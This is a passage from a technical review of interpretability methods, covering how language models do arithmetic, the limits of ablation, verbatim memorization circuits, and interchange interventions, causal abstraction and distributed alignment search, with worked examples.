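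The researchers classed 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics, but their criterion was fairly loose for some rules. If a rule covers k prompts, a neuron qualifies when at least 60% of its own top k prompts are among them. That threshold is hard to reach by chance when the rule covers a single range of results. But a rule that applies when the first number is even covers half of all prompts, so a neuron that doesn't respond to evenness would still reach about 50% by chance. A neuron could also match any of many rules, which the researchers had drawn up after looking at the neurons.

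The ablations are better evidence. For each heuristic, the researchers took 100 prompts that it should help with and 100 that it shouldn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. They zeroed all the neurons they had assigned to that heuristic. Accuracy on the prompts it should help with fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

This is the kind of selective failure that Evans's reasoning predicts for a shared part. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the failure is only partial. Some neurons don't respond to all the prompts they should, and several heuristics contribute to the answer for every prompt, so the others can often still produce it when one is removed.

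To test the second reason, they removed neurons, for each prompt, from several of the heuristics that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from different stages of training, removing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable heuristics brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, whereas some small networks memorise before they generalise.

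These results make a table of whole answers unlikely, because the same neurons help answer many different questions. They are weaker evidence against an algorithm. The researchers identified many of the neurons partly by how much they promoted the correct answer, so removing them should reduce accuracy however the network computes the answer. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 might do a rough subtraction itself, or it might read a result that earlier layers have already computed. In the second case, the heuristics could be the last stage of an algorithm.

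### Two other accounts of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is such an algorithm. They studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number resemble a point on a helix. One part grows steadily with the number, and other parts go around circles, returning to the same position every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a circle with period T, the number a has coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

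Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn. They add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token position, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

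To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it an addition question with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number. At the best layer, inserting the real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting a helix described by nine values raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose summary of the activations, also with nine values, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing only the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations altogether.

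Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network combines the two helices using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this calculation. The evidence was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle with period 10. They do disagree about whether the network first forms the sum as a single intermediate value. Ablation is a poor test of this, because removing the circles would also break heuristics that read them. Exchanging activations between two sums tests it more directly.

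*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a different division of labour in one of Anthropic's Claude models. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at something like 92. Another path responds to the final digits, 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5. If the estimate is off by less than 5, only one answer with the right last digit is possible, in this case 95.

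If this account is right, a model without the path for last digits should give answers of about the right size with unreliable final digits. Without the estimate, it should get the last digit right but often miss by a multiple of ten. Removing only the part for 6 and 9 should affect 36 + 59, 16 + 89 and every other sum with those last digits, but not 36 + 58. That part works like an entry in a small table of digit sums, and many questions use the same entry.

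*The Shape of Addition* (2026) covers geometric structures, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) covers neurons and sums written in symbols, words and code. Varying the notation is a useful addition to Evans's test. If a neuron holds a general rule about numbers, removing it should affect "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" as well as "36 + 59". If removing it affects only one of them, the rule is tied to that notation.

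Two tasks may use the same component in different ways, so checking for shared components isn't enough. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore also measures cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another.

### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

There is a good case that the model implements an algorithm. For every question, it checks which rules apply, adds up their votes and picks the answer with the most support. The votes are intermediate values that a researcher could write into a causal model. This meets the broad definition of an algorithm and also seems to satisfy Stabler's second level.

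Nikankin and colleagues answer no, because they have in mind a narrower, "robust" kind of algorithm, such as the column addition that children learn. Each step of column addition uses the result of the one before, and the method works for numbers of any length. The heuristics work in parallel, and their combined effect isn't guaranteed to favour the right answer. Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions correctly with numbers up to 300, but 84% of multiplications. The questions it got wrong had slightly more applicable heuristics on average than those it got right, but together those heuristics promoted the right answer slightly less.

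Whether the rules cover the questions systematically matters more than the choice of definition. Suppose a network has a rule for every possible last digit and one for every range of ten. Together, the rules for "ends in 5" and "90 to 99" pick out 95, and similar pairs pick out all the other answers. Such a bag of rules is hard to distinguish from an algorithm that works out the last digit and the tens separately. If the rules leave gaps or often disagree, "bag" is the more useful term, because people will then know to expect scattered errors.

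Calling the mechanism an algorithm also doesn't mean that it would work on longer numbers. All four models in the study treat numbers up to several hundred as single symbols, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### How ablation misleads

Removing an important part may do little damage because other parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with seven billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a player professionally plays. They compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much the layer's own output added to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts.

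For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the leading answer's score by less than the layer had contributed to it. The fall should have been at least as large as that contribution, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. But after the researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

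This model compensated for removed parts even though it had never trained with dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout teaches networks to compensate. McGrath and colleagues could only guess at the cause in this model.

Compensation makes a negative result hard to interpret, because a network that still answers a group of questions correctly without a part may normally use that part to answer them. Compensation could also distort the main comparison in Evans's test, for example if the network compensates more for one group of questions than for the other. Researchers can reduce the problem by also measuring each part's direct contribution and by removing likely substitutes along with the part. Nikankin and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt test partly does the second, since it removes several heuristics that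 support the same answer.

Ablation can also do too much damage, because it may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Setting a neuron to zero can do this if the neuron is rarely near zero. Fixing activations at their average can do it too. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles, the average of all the positions is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any number. Later layers haven't been trained on such inputs, so they may fail even on questions that don't depend on the missing information.

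Values from another real prompt are usually safer, although they may not fit with the rest of the activations. The results also vary with the prompt chosen, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts. A claim is more convincing if it holds for more than one kind of replacement.

### Recalling text word for word

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text exactly, almost certainly by retrieving something stored. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the parts responsible in GPT-Neo-125m, a small model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 16 million Wikipedia passages and kept 4,047 cases in which it produced the next 50 exactly.

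They then shortened each opening until the model no longer continued with the memorised text, which gave them pairs of nearly identical prompts. After "is a Pakistani field", the model continues with the memorised "hockey". If the last word is instead the model's own prediction, "politician", it continues with "who" and leaves the memorised text. Lasy and colleagues also built a second set of pairs to study what makes the model start reciting.

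They used the second set to identify 141 connections between components, 0.43% of the total, that seemed to control the start of a recitation. They tested these connections on the first set by replacing their values with values from the run that had left the memorised text. The share of cases in which the model's top choice was the memorised token fell from 97% to 12%. Replacing the values on random sets of connections had almost no effect. Replacing those on the same 141 connections also lowered the share for other kinds of text, from 77.6% to 9.3% on code from GitHub and from 90.5% to 5.2% on general web pages.

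If the connections really control retrieval, this is close to a real example of Davies's memory. Computer code and athletes' biographies share no rule about what comes next, yet changing the same few connections stops the model from reciting either. Many answers failing together would then show only that they share a means of access.

However, a simpler possible explanation is that the connections just carry information about the last word, which differs between the two runs in each pair. Replacing "field" with "politician" should make "hockey" disappear whether or not the model had memorised the sentence. Lasy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the change promotes other words and doesn't act on memorisation in particular. A good control would make the same replacement while the model continues ordinary text that it has not memorised. If its predictions change just as much,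 the connections are not specific to memory.

The effect also depended heavily on the matched pairs. When Lasy and colleagues used zeros or averages as replacements instead, the circuits performed poorly, which they attribute to the unfamiliar states these replacements create. Starting a recitation was also much harder than stopping one. On general web pages, a circuit of 14 connections raised the share of memorised tokens from 5.2% to only 23.8%.

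Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit triggers the model to recite a memorised passage, while the text is stored across much of the network. This would fit earlier work on the same model, in which memorised passages were hard to change even when researchers targeted the weights that seemed most responsible. If so, disabling that circuit would stop the model from reciting a passage but leave the passage in its weights, and a different prompt might still bring it out.

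## Exchanging activations to find an algorithm's intermediate values

Ablation did not show whether some neurons in Llama3-8B do a rough subtraction themselves or only use its result. Interchange interventions suit such questions better because they replace a value with a different one instead of destroying it. A proposed algorithm then predicts exactly which new answer should appear.

### The procedure

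Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with an imaginary network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third to the result. To find out whether the network does the same, researchers would take these steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model. It has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and its output is S + z.
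2. Propose a place in the network for S, such as a particular group of units in one layer.
3. Choose two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6).
4. Work out the algorithm's prediction. On the source, S is 9. With that value in place of its own, the base gives 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Make the same exchange in the network. Run it on the source and record the activations at the proposed place. Then run it on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish.
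6. Compare the network's output with the prediction. Left alone, the network answers 6 and 15, so an answer of 12 is a good sign.
7. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and compute the IIA, the share of exchanges that match the prediction.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers choose the algorithm first and then look for it in the network. The test can therefore only support an algorithm that somebody has thought of.

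A high IIA is also weak evidence if most of the exchanges shouldn't change the output. When S has the same value on the base and the source, the algorithm predicts the base's ordinary answer, which the network would give even if the exchanged activations had no effect. Geiger, Lu and colleagues paid particular attention to "impactful" pairs, for which the exchange should change the output. They also left out inputs that the network got wrong, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count against the explanation.

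### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating its activations. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm and running the algorithm. The condition "commutes", meaning that both sides give the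 same result, and it must hold for every intervention that ω covers. These interventions include setting the inputs, so a network that meets the condition also computes the algorithm's function.

For one intermediate variable and n possible inputs, there are n² ordered pairs of a base b and a source s, and

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the exchange) / n²

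In the simplest case, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of activations. The groups don't overlap, and some activations may belong to none of them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers only need to specify the groups and what the inputs and outputs mean; they don't need to know in advance how the activations encode a value. For example, S is 9 on the input (4, 5, 6), so the activations that the adding network produces in the group proposed for S must stand for 9. If another input produces the same activations in that group but has a different value of S, the proposal fails.

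Causal abstraction requires more than a matching sequence of states. It also specifies what must happen when someone puts the network into a state that its input would not have produced. But like ablation, it provides no evidence of stored instructions.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that takes two pairs of binary inputs. The right answer is "yes" if the inputs match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂. B₁ is 1 if the inputs in the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The output is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

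The network's first layer has four units. ReLU, the operation that each applies, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is unequal, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The four units of the next layer hold ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up, which gives

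y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If exactly one pair is unequal, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no". If both pairs are unequal, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is "yes". The last two weights have to be negative because with +0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no".

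Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input is (0, 1, 0, 0). We can test whether the first two units carry B₁ by replacing the values they have on the base input with the values they have on the source input.

| Run | First-layer units | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's first two units | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

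The algorithm gives the same result. On the base input, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. The exchange sets B₁ to 0, so B₁ and B₂ now match and the answer becomes "yes", although both inputs give "no" without the exchange. The 16 possible inputs form 256 ordered pairs. Exchanging B₁ succeeds for every pair, and so does exchanging B₂, because the later layers depend only on d₁ and d₂. The IIA is therefore 100%.

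### The same function from a table

Now suppose another network does this task with 16 hidden units, one for each possible input. Each unit is 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. Eight of the units are labeled "yes", and the network outputs 1, meaning "yes", only if one of those eight is active. This network is a lookup table, and it gives the same answers as the first network.

With the same base and source, the active units are those for (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and both are labeled "no". Every "yes" unit is 0 in both runs, so exchanging its value leaves it at 0. There are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 ways to choose which units to exchange, and none of them produces "yes".

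A single pair is enough to reject the algorithm here, but a slightly different table could pass the same test by luck. Suppose the table outputs "no" if a "no" unit is active and "yes" otherwise. Exchanging only the unit for (1, 1, 0, 1) would switch that unit off and produce "yes", as the algorithm predicts. But the same exchange with (0, 0, 0, 0) as the source would also produce "yes", while the algorithm predicts "no" because the first two inputs are equal in both the base and the source. A fair test therefore needs many pairs, including some for which the algorithm predicts no change in the output.

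A raw IIA score can be misleading. B₁ is the same on the base and the source in half of the 256 pairs, so exchanging nothing already gives an IIA of 50%. The best choice of units in the original table network gives only 56% (144 of 256).

### Why trained networks need a rotation

The hand-built network reserves two units for each pair of inputs, but in a trained network each unit usually contributes to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It has two units:

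u₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, u₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if u₁ + u₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both statements are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network's output is always correct.

Suppose the hypothesis is that u₁ carries p and u₂ carries q. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, exchanging p should give "true". Exchanging u₁ raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, but u₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The algorithm is right, but the proposed location of p is wrong because both units contain some of p. The combination 0.94u₁ + 0.34u₂ equals p exactly. Exchanging that combination, while keeping the component at right angles to it fixed, changes the units to 0.60 and 1.28. The total is then 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

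If the two activations are a point on a plane, this amounts to turning the axes by 20 degrees before making the exchange. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the general formula:

h<sub>new</sub> = h<sub>base</sub> + R(Rᵀh<sub>source</sub> − Rᵀh<sub>base</sub>)

The columns of R are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and Rᵀh gives the coordinates of the activations h along them. The exchange replaces the base's coordinates along these vectors with the source's and changes nothing else.

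Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these directions by training. It exchanges activations using its current rotation, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the rotation slightly to make the predicted output more likely. It repeats this for many pairs, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Researchers still choose the layer and the number of directions for each variable. Boundless DAS, a later version introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of directions too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the hypothesis behind the method, which is that the activations split into separate subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder that doesn't affect behaviour.

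A rotation is more limited than an unrestricted alignment map, which can fit almost any algorithm to a network. For example, no rotation would make the algorithm fit the table network if that network simply adds up its "yes" units and compares the total with a threshold. After any exchange of this kind, the total is the sum of one number that depends only on the base and another that depends only on the source. A given source therefore adds the same number for every base, but the algorithm requires a source with an unequal first pair to push the answer towards "yes" for some bases and towards "no" for others.

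### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on networks they had trained to compare two pairs of objects. The task is the same as in the hand-built example, except that a random list of numbers represents each object and the test uses objects absent from the training data. All the networks had perfect accuracy. The table shows the best IIA that DAS reached for each of three algorithms, all of which also solve the task perfectly.

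| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs is equal | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

With only two possible answers, 0.5 is about chance level. The network therefore seems to work out both comparisons by the first layer and has presumably begun to combine them by the second. A search over groups of whole units would have missed this, since the best group in layer 1 scored only 0.60. The figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three runs and from the same exchanges used to train the rotation.

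Even when the score is perfect, the network may have only gathered the inputs that later layers need to compute the value, and not yet computed the value itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by trying to split the directions for "the first pair is equal" into parts that encode the identity of a single object. The IIA was 0.51, so these directions appear to encode the comparison itself.

The same check gave a different result in BERT, a language model trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". In layer 9, a variable for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 1.00. But exchanging the identity of one word within the directions found for that variable also worked, with an IIA of about 0.97. At that layer, BERT seems to represent both words and not to have reduced them to a relation yet.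 This check is needed to support any claim that a network has computed a value by a given layer.

### A sum inside a question about months

Feucht and colleagues used DAS on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model might move six places around a circle of twelve months, or it might add 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answers, but only the second has an intermediate value that distinguishes a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, which both convert to September.

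They first looked for where the model combines the month and the number of months given in the question. At the last position of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could exchange either one with an IIA above 95%. Immediately after that MLP, the IIA for the month was about 80 points lower and the answer could be exchanged, so the model seems to combine the two there.

Next they exchanged activations between different kinds of question. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months, and this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it answer an addition question with 14, or sometimes 114. In over 60% of these exchanges, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The model also gave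 different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, as the second method requires.

This is strong evidence for an intermediate sum, because 14 is neither in the question about months nor the answer to it. Nikankin and colleagues disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark over whether language models form a sum as a single value, and this model apparently does on these questions. It may also compute the answer in other ways, since a substantial minority of the exchanges failed.

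The exchanges also helped locate errors. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, its activations still produced the correct sum in 63% of exchanges. On "twenty months after October", for instance, it often reached 30 but failed to convert it into the right month.

### What a middling score means

An IIA of 78% might mean that the algorithm is roughly right for all inputs, or right for most and wrong for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by sorting the inputs. It links two inputs if exchanges between them succeed in both directions, then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. The inputs outside the group often have something in common that explains why the algorithm fails on them.

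They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, after training it to evaluate a logical formula. Three comparisons, o₁, o₂ and o₃, are each true or false, and the answer is

(o₁ and o₂) or o₃

A different formula, (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), always gives the same answer, so the outputs can't show which one the network follows. One location in layer 7 seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. But in the inputs for which this worked, "o₁ and o₂" was almost always false, which makes the answer the same as o₃, so the location probably carries o₃ instead. DAS then found another location with a nearly perfect IIA for "o₁ and o₂". This value is a step in only the first formula, so Li and colleagues conclude that the network follows that one. Searching equally hard for "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃" would be a good further test, because finding them would weaken that conclusion.

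In a similar case, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, another language model, read ten statements about who filled which container with what, then answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the right statement by its position in the list. This algorithm described the model well when the statement was among the first three or the last, but poorly when it was in between. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, so it must have found the middle statements some other way.

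Sorting inputs into groups can also make an explanation look better than it is. Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language people speak in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was around 98% for exchanges between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. These exchanges shouldn't change the language, so the high IIA is close to meaningless. Exchanges between cities with different languages mostly failed. Researchers who report a group of inputs on which an algorithm holds should also report how many exchanges within that group were supposed to change the answer.

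### Building the algorithm into a network

DAS adjusts the alignment map to fit the network. Interchange intervention training does the reverse: it keeps the alignment fixed and adjusts the network's weights until exchanges have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, demonstrate it with another network for "p and q". Its units are

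u₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q, u₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. All four answers are right. But with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, exchanging u₁ gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false" where the algorithm predicts "true". Six of the 32 possible exchanges fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%.

To correct this, the method treats the algorithm's prediction as the right answer for the exchanged run and updates the weights as in ordinary training. After one update, all 32 exchanges succeed and the four ordinary answers remain correct. Geiger, Wu and colleagues prove that if the training error on exchanges reaches zero for all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm can also be a causal abstraction when the error stays above zero, as it does in the example.

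They also tried larger tasks. In one, the network receives four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should report. A digit from 0 to 3 points to the top right, one from 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and one from 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The algorithm's intermediate values are the identities of the four digits. On this task and two language tasks, training on exchanges did better than training the network to make the intermediate values readable from its activations, and better than giving it extra examples generated from the algorithm. Neither alternative forces the output to depend on the intermediate values the way exchanges do.

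These experiments show that a network can learn a chosen algorithm, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces it. They are useful for studying ordinary networks mainly because they give researchers networks whose algorithm is already known, on which to test their methods.

### Why a probe is not enough

Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a simple case in which a probe misleads. Their network computes x + y + z with three units, which hold x + y, x + y + z and z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, so someone might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. If it did, then running it on (1, 2, 3) while replacing the first unit's 3 with the 9 from (4, 5, 6) would change the answer from 6 to 12, but the answer stays at 6.

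They found a similar difference in a version of BERT that judged the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one contradicts the other. The proposed algorithm first works out the relations between matching phrases, then combines them to get the relation between the whole sentences. Probes could read the relation between the two object phrases from nearly every location the researchers examined, even after correcting for how easily a probe learns arbitrary labels. But exchanging activations indicated that only a few of those locations affected the answer in the way the algorithm requires.

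Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions that an internal state should meet to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. An exchange makes the state wrong and tests whether the system uses the information. In the hand-built network, the exchanged units indicate that the first pair is unequal when the input is (1, 1), and the network answers as if that were true.

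Probes take little compute, so they are still useful for deciding where to try an exchange. Using the two together can also rule out a plausible explanation. For example, Llama-3.1-8B probably does not answer questions about months by moving around a circle of months, although language models are known to arrange the months that way. Feucht and colleagues used probes to find this circle at the word for the month. At the last position, where the model combines the month with the number to add, their probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. By exchanging activations, they located the answer earlier, just after the MLP in layer 18.

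## Why a passed exchange test can mislead, and which controls to run

Sometimes an exchange test succeeds because the alignment map, rather than the network, computes the algorithm's steps. A rotation can do little of this computation, which is why no rotation could make the comparison algorithm fit a lookup table that adds up its "yes" units. More flexible maps can do all of it, so they can make a network appear to use an algorithm it doesn't use, even with an IIA of 100%.

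### A map that changes the stored answer

A small circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrates the problem. It does the same task as the hand-built network, which answers "yes" if the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. The usual algorithm compares two variables, B₁ and B₂, which record whether each pair matches. The circuit instead has internal values D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, while D₂ is the final answer (1 for "yes"), computed from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies D₂ and does not depend on D₁.

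Someone could still find both of the algorithm's variables in this circuit by using the following map:

B₁ = D₁, and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0

These values are always correct. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0). On the base, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so the map gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. On the source, B₁ is 0. Exchanging B₁ makes both variables 0, so the algorithm predicts "yes". To make the exchange in the circuit, we have to translate these values back into D₁ and D₂. B₁ = 0 means D₁ is 0, and B₂ = 0 means D₂ differs from D₁, so D₂ must be 1. The circuit then answers "yes", as predicted.

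This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But the circuit never combines two separate comparisons. The exchange succeeds only because translating back changes D₂, the stored answer, and exchanging D₁ alone would have no effect. No rotation could get all of these exchanges right, because replacing one source with another would then shift D₂ by the same amount for every base. Under the algorithm, when the source's B₁ changes from 1 to 0, the answer must change from "yes" to "no" for some bases and from "no" to "yes" for others.

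### Any algorithm fits any network that does the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen in almost any network. They describe an exchange in three steps. A map φ translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, the coordinates for one variable take their values from the source, and the inverse map φ⁻¹ translates the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues let φ be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes every exchange on every network that meets five conditions:

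1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
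5. The network does the task correctly.

The theorem covers exchanges that use values from real inputs, which is the kind researchers normally make.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network looks up sums modulo 59 in a table, and the proposed algorithm counts forward one step at a time. The second condition requires the activations to identify the question, so the map can give each question new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole question. This is possible because a real number can take more values than there are questions. One of the coordinates is labelled "position after ten steps". The position can be worked out from the question (for 54 + 12, the count is at 5 after ten steps), so the coordinate doesn't need to contain the position itself.

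Suppose the test exchanges that coordinate, with 40 + 30 as the base and 54 + 12 as the source. One coordinate then identifies 54 + 12, and the others identify 40 + 30. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the inverse map can translate it into any unused activations. The algorithm predicts 25, because the count is 5 with 20 steps left. The map can match this prediction by translating the combination into activations that make the network answer 25, such as activations very close to those for 25 + 0. The third condition ensures that activations with this answer exist, and some are always unused because a small enough change to the activations doesn't change the answer. The full proof builds a map like this for each layer in turn.

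The network outputs 25, but all the counting happened when the map was built. Stabler's definitions have the same loophole, since they allow the decoding to do the whole computation.

The theorem is somewhat less worrying than it sounds, because it assumes activations with unlimited precision. A 16-bit activation has only 65,536 possible values, too few to give each text a language model might read its own value. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the map from a limited number of examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. How much the problem matters in practice depends on what maps can learn.

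### What flexible maps learned in practice

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a small network compares two pairs of objects, using three kinds of map: one that picks out single units, one that rotates, and a reversible neural network with ten layers. With rotations, they found, as earlier researchers had, that the IIA for the comparisons falls substantially by the third layer. With the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, which removes the evidence that rotations seemed to give about where the small network makes its comparisons.

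They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of more than 80%. It had trained on 1.28 million exchanges, more than the about 1.05 million examples the ordinary network had trained on.

For one algorithm, IIA stayed at around 50%, which is chance level, with every map. This algorithm copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small for this case, because further experiments suggested that the first object could be identified from the activations.

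The results for language models were more extreme. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and must complete a sentence in which Kristi gives something to someone. The right completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the IIA was 100% on untrained models of every size. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task.

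The 410M model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the model was trained. Smaller reversible networks reached a perfect score only later in training. The score for a rotation rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end.

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, since they fail the fifth condition. They probably fit the algorithm anyway because IIA counts only runs with an exchange. When nothing is exchanged, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network gives its own, often wrong, answer. After an exchange, the map can steer the network towards the right name. There are also only two names to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

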